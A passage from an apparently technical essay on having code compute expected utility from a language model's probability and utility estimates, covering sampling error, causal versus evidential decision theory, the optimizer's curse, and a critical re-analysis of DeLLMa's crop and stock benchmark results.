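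U = (product of the gates) × (sum of the qualities)

A carrier without a licence scores 0 however fast it is, while a slow carrier with good tracking can still score highest. The developer also sets each quality's weight, so people can see the trade-off between speed and tracking and object to it.

Marom recommends defining every part as an observable event. "The user is happy with the product" is hard to estimate, but a model can give a probability that the user opens the app at least three times in the next week. That probability can later be checked against what the user did, so part of the utility can be tested like a forecast.

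In Marom's test, three models recommended ten films out of 50 to each of 20 people who wanted romantic comedies. The models knew how each person had rated 100 earlier films. A recommendation counted as a success if the film belonged to both genres and the person had given it at least 4 out of 5. One prompt described the wish in ordinary words, a second did so more forcefully, and a third told the model to maximize

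(expected rating) × P(comedy) × P(romance)

| Model | Ordinary words | Forceful words | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 45% | 50% |

The figures are the share of recommendations that succeeded. The formula helped every model, but its prompt also had the models list candidates and estimate each part separately, which may account for some of the gain. The formula also differs slightly from the goal. A film certain to get a 3 has a higher expected rating than one with even chances of a 1 and a 4, but only the second can succeed, because success requires a rating of at least 4. The probability of reaching that rating would have been a better first factor.

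UtilityMax is a form of prompting, so the model itself makes the estimates, multiplies them and chooses. A wrapper could use the same formula but do the multiplying and choosing in code. Multiplying separate estimates assumes that the parts are independent, as it did with the factors on the farm. Marom warns that weaker models, whose estimates are less well calibrated, may do worse with a formula than with a prompt in ordinary language.

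### Questions about gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof suggests a way to measure the distances between utilities directly. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, the user compares having it for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The probability q is adjusted until the user is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so the outcome's utility is also q.

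For the firm with the shipment, the outcome in between is the insured one, worth 9,400, and the firm is indifferent at q = 0.94. The small trader, for whom losing an uninsured shipment has a utility of −20,000, is indifferent at q = 29,400 / 30,000 = 0.98. The decision thresholds are 1 − q, which gives 0.06 for the firm and 0.02 for the trader. With only these three outcomes, the question about the gamble is the insurance decision itself, so the method saves no work. It is useful when there are many outcomes, because one question for each puts them all on the same scale.

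A wrapper can put these questions to the user or to a model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. They found that answers followed the axioms of rational choice more closely when the models reasoned first. They then fitted the utility function u(x) = x^ρ to the choices of a small Qwen3 reasoning model. If ρ is 1, utility equals money, and if ρ is below 1, each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. The fitted ρ was close to 1, and the model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payout began to exceed the sure sum.

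The utilities such a model gives for sums of money are therefore mostly the sums themselves. It would treat the small trader like the large firm unless the prompt described the trader's situation, and describing attitudes in words is imprecise. When the prompt told the model to feel even mild fear, the model stopped gambling altogether. Users are a better source for their own attitude to risk, though their answers have known biases too. Many people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

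Few users will answer hundreds of questions about gambles. A practical compromise is for the model to rank the outcomes and the user to answer questions about only a handful of them, spread from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The code can then interpolate the remaining utilities, using the ranking only for the order of the outcomes and the user's answers for the differences in utility between them.

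### The user's utilities or the model's own

A wrapper that has a model rank outcomes for a user relies on the assumption that the model applies the user's goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption for medical diagnosis, with the same four models and four conditions as in its tests of stated probabilities. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

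The researchers worked backwards from choices to costs. If a model diagnoses the disease whenever its stated probability is above 0.2, and never defers, the threshold formula implies that it treats a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm. Real choices are less tidy, so they assumed that the chance of choosing an action a falls smoothly as its expected cost L(a) rises:

P(a) = e^−L(a) / Σ e^−L(a′)

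The sum runs over all three actions. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that made each model's choices most probable. Only the ratios between the penalties have meaning.

The fitted costs accounted for 61 to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models gave when asked accounted for only 24 to 58%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because they were estimated from these same decisions. The models typically overstated how much weight they gave to missed cases. Asking a model what trade-off it makes is therefore a poor way to learn it.

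The researchers also put specific costs into the prompt. The fitted ratios usually moved towards them, but many stopped short, some overshot, and a minority moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort came close to the target most often, and DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often. Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the prompt contained no new information about costs.

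This is a strong argument for keeping the costs in code. If the user supplies them as numbers and the code applies them, it doesn't matter whether the model would have adopted them. A developer still has to check that no cost is missing, since small models often fail to notice when one is. If the rankings are elicited from the model, there is still a risk that it won't fully adopt the user's goal. The study tested decisions, not rankings, but a model that only partly adopts costs stated as numbers may well only partly adopt a goal described in words.

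### How stable elicited utilities are

If models fall back on utilities of their own, it matters whether those utilities are stable. The best-known evidence that they are comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model saw every pair it compared in both orders and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ²:

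P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicted choices left out of the fit better for larger language models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models.

One of their tests checks whether such scores can be used to calculate expected utility. They included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. A builder can run the same test by adding a few gambles to the outcomes the model ranks. If a gamble's score is far from the average of its parts, the scores are unsuitable for an expected-utility calculation.

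*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, this time when choosing between real tasks instead of descriptions of the world. But the utilities may not predict behavior far beyond the kind of choices used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then gave seven models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low in 51% of the judged pairs, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece in 77% of pairs.

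This result is less of a problem for a wrapper than it sounds, because the code needs scores that describe the model's comparisons, not its motivation. Changes in the comparisons themselves are more serious. For example, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries on a scale with a neutral option, and GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equally valuable. When the researchers removed the neutral option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers to 48 to 100% of the questions about stated preferences, depending on the model. A ranking prompt that does not allow ties can therefore make indifference look like a preference.

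Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models choose an outcome more often as it gets better. They took 100 outcomes from the collection of Mazeika and colleagues and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The models compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. They should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, but on average this held across all versions for only 59.5% of the outcomes. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the figure ranged from 25 to 80%. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

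The test is strict, since one small dip fails a series, and most series rose overall. Still, the results do not support the idea that larger models are reliably more coherent, because the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the largest from 41% to 59%, but it lowered GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%.

A wrapper can repair some of these reversals in code. When one outcome is clearly better than another, such as a higher profit or a shorter delay with everything else equal, *isotonic regression* replaces the scores with the closest ones that never fall as the outcome improves. If the scores need large corrections in these obvious cases, they are unlikely to be reliable in less obvious ones.

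## Computing expected utilities and picking the highest

Once the wrapper has a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome, the code only has to multiply, add and compare. With few states it can do this exactly, as it did for the shipment. The choice between apples and avocados has 729 states, so it takes 1,458 multiplications.

A computer could also sum over the 43 million states of the seven-fruit problem in seconds, but no model could rank them all. A wrapper that calculates utilities from a formula doesn't need a ranking, and it can often shorten the sum too. If the revenue from each fruit depends only on that fruit's price and yield, the other 14 factors can be ignored, which leaves nine combinations per fruit.

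### Averaging over sampled states

When the utilities come from rankings, the code has to work with a sample. Liu and colleagues estimate the expected utility of an action a as

U(a) ≈ (1/n) · Σ u(s, a)

where the sum runs over the n sampled states. There are no probabilities in this formula because likely states already turn up more often in the sample. A developer who also multiplied by p(s) would count the probabilities twice.

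A different sample would give a somewhat different average. The typical size of this error is the *standard error*, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the action's utility across the states. If σ is 0.8 and the code draws 64 states, the standard error is 0.8/8 = 0.1. *Stochastic Simulation* (Dorsman and Mandjes, 2018) gives the usual interval as the estimate plus or minus a multiple of σ/√n. With a multiple of about 2, the average will be within about 0.2 of the exact sum in 95% of samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many states.

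The code's choice depends on the difference between two averages. For actions a and b, the variance of that difference is

(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2 · Cov(a, b)) / n

The covariance measures how much the two utilities rise and fall together. If the code draws separate states for each action, the covariance is zero. With σ = 0.8 for both actions and 64 states each, the standard error of the difference is 0.14. If the code uses the same states for both actions and the utilities have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.045. To get that precision from separate samples, the code would need 640 states per action.

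Suppose one action's true expected utility is 0.1 higher than another's. The code would pick the wrong action about 24% of the time with separate samples for each action, and about 1% of the time with shared samples. DeLLMa shares samples across actions for this reason.

Simulation researchers call the technique *common random numbers*. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain that it works best when changes affect the alternatives in the same direction. A drought that hurts apples probably hurts pears as well. But for a stall that can sell either umbrellas or ice cream, using the same sampled weather for both would make the comparison noisier, because weather that helps one product hurts the other. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports this effect in simulations of a fairly typical inventory problem. To check whether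 a comparison is too noisy, the code can calculate the difference in utility between the two best actions in each of the n sampled states, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √n. If the gap between the two actions' average utilities is no larger than the result, the sample is too small to separate them.

The standard error covers only the luck of the draw, not errors in the elicited probabilities.

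### Rare states in a small sample

Sampling works poorly for decisions like the one about the shipment. With a loss probability of 0.04, the exact sum gives an expected utility of 9,600 for going uninsured and 9,400 for insuring. A sample of 64 states contains 2.56 losses on average, but about a quarter of samples contain four or more. The average for going uninsured is then at most 9,375, so the code wrongly buys the insurance. Another 7% of samples contain no losses, so every sampled value is 10,000 and the code calculates a standard error of zero, even though its estimate is 400 too high.

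*Importance sampling* draws rare states more often than their probability warrants and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. A state s that has probability p(s), and that the code draws with probability q(s), gets the weight p(s)/q(s). *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques* (Haas, 2020) applies the method to a machine that rarely fails. It simulates the machine as if each fault were as likely to get worse as to be repaired.

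For the shipment, the code could draw a loss half of the time. Each loss then has a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 and counts as 10,000 × 0.08 = 800. The average over all draws estimates the expected loss, which is 400. With 64 draws, its standard error is 50, compared with 245 for ordinary sampling. If only one or two factors are dangerous, summing over those exactly and sampling the rest is even simpler.

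### Actions that change the state

Like the basic formula, DeLLMa uses the same p(s) for every action, because its forecast depends on the background text but not on which fruit is planted. This is harmless here, since planting ten acres of avocados won't change the climate or the market price. But it causes errors when an action is meant to change the state.

Suppose the firm can pay 100 to fit the shipment with a tracker, which deters thieves and lowers the probability of a loss from 0.04 to 0.02. The tracker's expected utility is 10,000 × 0.98 − 100 = 9,700, the highest of the three options. If the code uses 0.04 for every action, it calculates 9,500 for the tracker and rejects it. The code would reject the tracker at any price, however well it worked.

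Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a similar example about a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Not studying is more fun whether or not the student passes, so it has the higher expected utility if the probability of passing is the same either way. If that probability is 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise, studying has the higher expected utility, 0.1 against −0.6. Savage's theory assumes that states don't depend on actions. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes how Richard Jeffrey later extended the calculation to states that do.

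The wrapper doesn't have to elicit every probability again for every action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a formula by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that separates the factors an action cannot influence, K, from those it can, C:

U(a) = Σ p(K) · Σ p(C | K, a) · u(C, K, a)

The firm cannot influence storms, so the wrapper asks for their probability once. It then asks for the probability of a loss in each kind of weather, with and without the tracker:

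| | Calm (0.9) | Storm (0.1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Tracker | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

### Causes and evidence

The developer also has to decide whether "the probability of a loss with a tracker" means how likely the shipment would be to get lost if the firm fitted a tracker, or how likely a loss is given that a shipment has one. The two can differ a lot. If firms fit trackers mainly on dangerous routes, 5% of tracked shipments might get lost and only 2% of the others, even though every tracker reduces the risk. A wrapper that used these two rates would score the tracker at 9,400 and doing without it at 9,800.

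Decision theorists have a formula for each meaning. *Evidential decision theory* uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the action:

U_e(a) = Σ p(s | a) · u(s, a)

*Causal decision theory* replaces it with p_a(s), the probability that the state would occur if the person took the action:

U_c(a) = Σ p_a(s) · u(s, a)

A standard case in which they disagree comes from the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, cigarette companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The suggestion was false, but imagine someone who believes it. Schwarz gives this person the following utilities:

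| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The person thinks 80% of smokers have the gene and will get cancer, compared with 20% of non-smokers. The evidential formula gives −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 for smoking and −10 × 0.2 = −2 for not smoking, so not smoking has the higher expected utility. The causal formula uses the same probability of cancer for both choices, because the person's genes are already fixed. Smoking is then better by 1, whatever that probability is.

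Causal theorists object that the evidential formula has the person give up a pleasure merely to avoid bad news. Its defenders reply that the gene would work through a noticeable desire to smoke, so someone who feels the desire already has the evidence, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Once the calculation includes the desire, the two conditional probabilities are equal and both formulas recommend smoking.

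This reply, known as the tickle defence, is useful for designing a wrapper. If the prompt includes the route, a firm's decision to fit a tracker is no longer much evidence about the danger, so the evidential probability moves close to the causal one.

The defence doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the second box. Taking only the closed box has the higher expected utility under the evidential formula, while taking both has the higher expected utility under the causal formula, because the contents are already fixed. Philosophers have argued about which choice is right for more than 50 years without agreeing.

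Few users of a wrapper will face such a predictor. A firm considering a tracker wants to know how it would affect the risk of loss, so the causal question is the right one. The prompt should ask, "If the firm fitted a tracker to this shipment, how likely would a loss be?" Asking how often tracked shipments get lost could lead the model to report the misleading 5%.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest estimate creates a further problem, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named it and worked out its size. Suppose several options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The code picks the highest, which is probably one of those that are too high. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value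 by the following amounts:

| Number of options | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 7 | 1.35σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |

With seven equally good fruits and a standard error of 0.1 for each, the winner would look 0.135 better than it is.

The options don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value, and call the option with the highest estimate the *winner* and the truly best option the *best*. Then

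V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(winner) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second step holds because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The first difference, the disappointment, is at least as large as the last, so its average is zero or more.

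The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, because the code then picks the best option more reliably, but it weakens slowly. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the code picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.54σ. The original paper reported 0.22σ because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

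Picking the highest estimate also causes less overestimation when the options share errors. If the model overestimates the price of all fruit, every option looks better by a similar amount, so none gains an advantage. Evaluating every option on the same sampled states helps in the same way. If the errors for the seven fruits have a correlation of 0.9, the average overestimate for the chosen fruit falls from 1.35σ to 0.43σ.

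A decision can be good even if the estimate behind it is inflated. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the bias in the winner's estimate from the *regret*, the value lost by choosing an option that isn't the best. If the seven fruits are equally good, the farmer loses nothing by planting the one with the highest estimate, but will be disappointed by the harvest.

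The curse leads to worse decisions when the code compares the winner with an option whose value is known more precisely. Suppose the firm can choose among seven carriers, each of which really loses 7% of such shipments. The model's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the seven estimates will average about 0.07 − 1.35 × 0.01 = 0.0565. At that figure, the code calculates an expected utility of 9,435 for shipping uninsured with the seemingly safest carrier and 9,400 for insuring, so it rejects insurance even though the true expected utility of shipping uninsured is 9,300. An underestimate this large would be much less common with only one carrier.

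One remedy is to use separate data for choosing an action and for estimating its value. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), which discusses the same bias in the maximum of several sample averages, calls such cross-validation the most common alternative. A wrapper could pick the action with half of its sampled states and estimate its expected utility with the other half. This removes the bias that comes from sampling but not the errors in the elicited probabilities, because both halves rely on those probabilities.

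### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with a *prior*, a description of what one would expect of such options before analysing them. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = w · V + (1 − w) · m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

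The larger the error, the closer the corrected value is to the prior mean. The code then picks the option with the highest corrected value. Take a prior mean of 5, a prior standard deviation of 2, and two options:

| Option | Estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 7.4 |

B is the better choice even though A has the higher estimate. A's estimate of 10 is too unreliable to be much evidence about A, while B's estimate of 8 is almost as reliable as a measurement.

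If all the options have the same prior and the same error, they have the same weight, and the correction doesn't change their order. It can still change how an option compares with something outside the group. Suppose the firm expected, before asking the model, that carriers lose about 7% of shipments, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between carriers. The weight is then 0.2, and the lowest estimate rises from 0.0565 to 0.0673. That carrier still looks safest, but its estimate is now above the firm's threshold of 0.06, so the code buys the insurance.

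Options that depend on rare states with extreme utilities are the most exposed to the curse. An error in a probability changes the expected utility in proportion to the stakes. If the model gives a chance of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the expected utility changes by 1 when the prize is 1,000, and by 10,000 when the prize is 10 million. A long shot therefore has a large σ, and in a long list of options, the top one may well be there because the model doubled a tiny probability. Likewise, among many risky actions, the code will tend to pick one whose danger the model has underestimated. Past cases are also least useful for checking these small probabilities.

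The correction depends on the prior, and critics doubt that anyone knows which prior to use. After describing the Bayesian solution, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from. Readers raised the same doubt in the comments on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends the method. One pointed out that the corrected values are also estimates, based on guesses about the prior and the size of the errors.

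Those guesses can change which option is picked. In the example with A and B, A would have the higher corrected value if the prior standard deviation were above about 4.6 instead of 2, or if the prior mean were above about 7.3 instead of 5. Smith and Winkler's guarantee that the winner will not disappoint on average holds only if the prior is right.

A partial answer is a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. The variance of the estimates across similar options should be roughly τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ². If the standard deviation is 0.011 for the seven carriers' estimates and 0.01 for the errors, it is only about 0.005 for the true rates. Seven options are very few for this calculation, but a firm with estimates for hundreds of carriers could rely on it more.

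Ben-Haim prefers not to use a prior. The user names a minimum acceptable value, and the code picks the option that can withstand the largest error, in multiples of σ, before falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 6, A can withstand an error of (10 − 6)/4 = 1σ and B one of (8 − 6)/1 = 2σ, so B wins again. With a minimum of 7.5, A wins. The user's judgement still decides the result, though a minimum acceptable profit is probably easier to name than the spread of true values.

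Both methods also need σ. A wrapper can measure part of it by eliciting the probabilities several times, restarting the model's reasoning each time, and calculating the expected utilities from each set. The spread of the results reflects how much the model's answers vary but not the errors it repeats every time, so a σ measured this way is likely to be too small and the correction too weak.

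## Results on choosing crops and stocks

DeLLMa also has the most detailed published test of any wrapper. Liu and colleagues ran the main experiments in January 2024 and presented the final version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do, but the paper gives enough detail to work out what the scores depend on.

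### The two tasks

In the farming task, each model chose which of seven fruits (apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears) to grow on ten acres in California. The background was a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021, which each model first condensed from 8,721 words to fewer than 700. The researchers checked these summaries for errors. The right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year.

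The crop task simplifies a farmer's problem. The goal in the prompt was the highest profit, but the scoring used revenue and left out the cost of water and labour. It also left out the years a newly planted fruit tree takes to bear.

In the stock task, the model had to choose one stock to buy with $10,000 on December 1, 2023, and sell on December 29. It received only the current price and 24 monthly prices for each stock. The options were AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The right answer was the stock with the highest return that month.

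Each task has 120 instances, one for every combination of two or more of the seven options.

### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with three ways of prompting the same model. Direct prompting used a single answer. *Self-consistency* took the majority vote of five answers, which were often identical. The third method was the chain of prompts described earlier, which ends with the model's own decision.

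They also tested three variants of DeLLMa. *Pairs* and *Top1* follow the procedure described earlier, with 64 states. They differ only in that *Pairs* uses every comparison in a ranking, while *Top1* uses just those with the top item. *Naive* has the model rank a single batch of 50 outcomes and draws different states for each action.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, list the GPT-4 scores by number of options. The table compares direct prompting with DeLLMa-Pairs and adds the score expected from guessing:

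| Options | Instances | Guessing | Crops, direct | Crops, DeLLMa | Stocks, direct | Stocks, DeLLMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 50% | 62% | 90% | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 35 | 33% | 40% | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| 4 | 35 | 25% | 17% | 60% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 21 | 20% | 0% | 76% | 10% | 62% |
| 6 | 7 | 17% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 120 | 30% | 27.5% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 61.7% |

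Top1 scored 66.7% on crops and 62.5% on stocks. Self-consistency did no better than direct prompting (27.5% and 25.8%), and the chain of prompts did better only on crops (38.3% and 23.3%). Naive scored clearly below the other two variants on crops and only slightly above the prompting methods on stocks.

Liu and colleagues' best runs of DeLLMa scored 73.3% on crops and 64.2% on stocks. With the direct prompt, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 33.3% on crops and 35.0% on stocks, barely better than guessing. It cost $0.21 per instance, compared with $0.09 to $0.37 for DeLLMa.

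DeLLMa needs much more text than direct prompting. With four fruits to choose from, direct prompting took one call and about 500 words, and self-consistency took five calls and 2,500 words. DeLLMa took three calls and 5,200 words with 16 states, and ten calls and 20,600 words with 64. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of states, from 4 to 64, and with the overlap between batches.

### One season and one month

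All 120 farming instances share the same seven results, the revenues of seven fruits in one year. The stock instances share the returns of seven stocks in one month. A single mistake about which option is best can therefore count dozens of times.

The best of the seven options is available in 63 of the 120 instances, because it can be combined with any non-empty subset of the other six (2⁶ − 1 = 63). The second-best option is the right answer in 31 instances, and the remaining five in 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. Choosing the best option whenever it is available and guessing in the other 57 instances would give 63 right answers plus about 19 by chance, for a total of 69%. This is higher than DeLLMa's best score on stocks and only slightly lower than its best score on crops.

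Conversely, a method that ranks all seven options correctly except for swapping the top two is wrong in the 32 instances where both are available. It scores 73.3%, losing about 27 percentage points by misjudging one close comparison between two fruits.

Scores can therefore vary enormously by luck. Suppose a method puts the seven options in a random order and always picks the first one available. Let wⱼ be the number of options that come after the j-th on this list and really are worse than it. The method picks the j-th option when none of the earlier ones is available, and this is the right answer in 2^wⱼ − 1 instances. Adding these up gives

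correct answers = Σ (2^wⱼ − 1)

Over all 5,040 possible orders, the average is 36.4 correct answers, or 30%, the same as for guessing independently in each of the 120 instances. But 9% of the orders score at least 64.2%, and 4% score at least 73.3%. Independent guesses would practically never score this high.

Reaching both scores by luck would be less likely, about 1 in 270 if the two tasks are unrelated. DeLLMa also draws new states for each instance instead of following one fixed order, so some of its luck should average out. However, 73.3% and 64.2% are the best scores from several variants and settings. The results are some evidence that DeLLMa helped GPT-4 on these tasks, but much weaker evidence than a 40-point lead across 120 instances suggests.

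The scoring is also flawed because it compares each choice with what happened, whereas maximizing expected utility means choosing what was best given the information at the time. If one fruit has a 60% chance of earning more than another, and the possible gains and losses are similar, planting the first is the right decision, but the benchmark will mark it wrong 40% of the time. For stocks, 24 monthly prices are very unlikely to contain enough information to pick the next month's winner, so a high score is probably mostly luck.

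Accuracy also counts near-best and very poor choices as equally wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore plot the utility of each choice as a share of the best available utility, which is one way to measure regret. Pairs and Top1 also perform best on crops by this measure.

### Why direct prompting did worse than guessing

Liu and colleagues argue that answers from the prompting methods echo the tone of the background text and don't account for how things might turn out differently. Their sample outputs suggest a simpler explanation for some of the errors, which is that GPT-4 chose the crop with the higher current revenue. When choosing between apples and grapefruit, it multiplied current prices by current yields and got about $4,600 per acre for apples and $11,100 for grapefruit. Grapefruit was a reasonable choice on those figures, but apples earned more the following year. GPT-4 also chose lemons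 over pears because lemons had higher current revenue, but pears earned more.

If a model favours an option that turns out badly, its accuracy falls as the number of options grows, because larger sets are more likely to include that option. The full set of seven always includes it, as do six of the seven possible sets of six. The zeros in the table therefore probably reflect one or two wrong favourites rather than an inability to handle many options.

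The farming task may therefore also have favoured DeLLMa. Among the six fruits whose figures appear in the sample prompts, apples had the lowest revenue per acre in 2021 and grapefruit the highest, but a year later apples were ahead of grapefruit. In such a year, any method that gives less weight to current revenue has an advantage. DeLLMa's ranking prompt includes the current figures, but it describes each outcome as a set of changes, such as "apple price: increase", which may have led the model to give the current figures less weight. Giving them less weight would be a disadvantage in a year when revenues hardly changed.

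In another sample output, GPT-4 mistakenly recommended grapes over avocados, claiming that grapes' higher yield made them more profitable per acre. It didn't multiply yield by price, which gives about $6,300 per acre for grapes and $7,000 for avocados. Avocados also earned more the next year. Code that multiplied these two numbers from the prompt would have ranked the two crops correctly without any forecast.

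DeLLMa's right answers don't always rest on good reasoning either. In the choice between apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 ranked highest the outcome of planting apples in a year when apple prices rise and both the price and the yield of grapefruit rise. Apple revenue would have to grow by 140% to match grapefruit's current revenue, so grapefruit would almost certainly be the better crop that year. GPT-4 also justified the ranking by saying that a continued drought was very likely. Ranking an outcome higher because its state is likely counts the probabilities twice, once in the utilities and again in the expected utility.

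### Whether the probabilities mattered

To test the forecasting step, Liu and colleagues kept the same factors and values but gave every value of a factor the same probability. They ran this test on crops, with 16 states per action. The table also includes the two forecast measures from earlier, for which lower is better:

| Model | Calibration error | Average −ln(p) | Accuracy, elicited probabilities | Accuracy, equal probabilities |
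|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.062 | 1.11 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.064 | 1.09 | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3 | 0.142 | 1.20 | 40.8% | 32.5% |

With GPT-4 and Gemini, using the elicited probabilities led to two more correct decisions out of 120. Adding irrelevant or redundant factors had a similar-sized effect, lowering accuracy by 2 to 5 points depending on the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeLLMa is robust to poor forecasts with these two models, and that the forecasting step helps overall.

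A less flattering explanation for the small difference is that the elicited probabilities were already close to equal. Liu and colleagues' conference slides list the weights behind the verbal labels, from 6 for "very likely" down to 1 for "very unlikely". With these weights instead of the illustrative ones used earlier, the climate ratings become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the ratings for supply chain disruptions become 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. Even if the model rates one value "very likely" and the other two "very unlikely", the first gets only 6/8, or 0.75. Replacing such forecasts with 1/3 for each value doesn't change much, so the test can't show how DeLLMa would do with confident but bad forecasts.

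The ranking prompt also lists the labels, as in "continued drought: very likely". If the labels stayed in the prompt when the sampling probabilities became equal, the model could still have used them.

With equal probabilities instead of its own, Claude 3 chose correctly in ten fewer of the 120 instances, a drop of 8.3 percentage points. This is odd because its forecasts were the worst of the three models' on both measures, so removing them should have reduced its accuracy the least. But a difference of ten instances would not be clear evidence of a real effect even if the instances were independent.

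A wrapper still needs probabilities. On the farm, a moderate change in the forecasts may leave the order of the fruits the same, because each has its own price and yield. But the probability matters a great deal in deciding whether to insure a shipment, where the threshold is 0.06. If the code gave equal probabilities to "lost" and "arrives", it would put the chance of loss at 0.5 and insure every shipment.

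### Calibration and accuracy

Liu and colleagues note that the models with better calibration also made better decisions. Claude 3 was the worst at both. But GPT-4 and Gemini had almost the same calibration error, and Gemini was slightly better on the second measure. GPT-4's decisions were still 12.5 points more accurate, so something other than the forecasts must explain the difference.

The calibration figures are also less impressive than they look. The paper reports an error of 0.062 for GPT-4 and 0.333 for a forecast that gives every value the same probability. But if each of three values gets a probability of 1/3 and exactly one occurs, the observed frequency is also 1/3, so the calibration error is 0. The reported 0.333 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that checks only a single value per factor.

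The researchers also replaced the true values with random ones 100 times. Against the random values, GPT-4's forecasts had an average error of 0.135 (standard deviation 0.092). Its error against the true values is less than one standard deviation below that average, as are the other two models' errors. With so few factors, even forecasts made with no knowledge of the season would often look this well calibrated.

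### Where the improvement may come from

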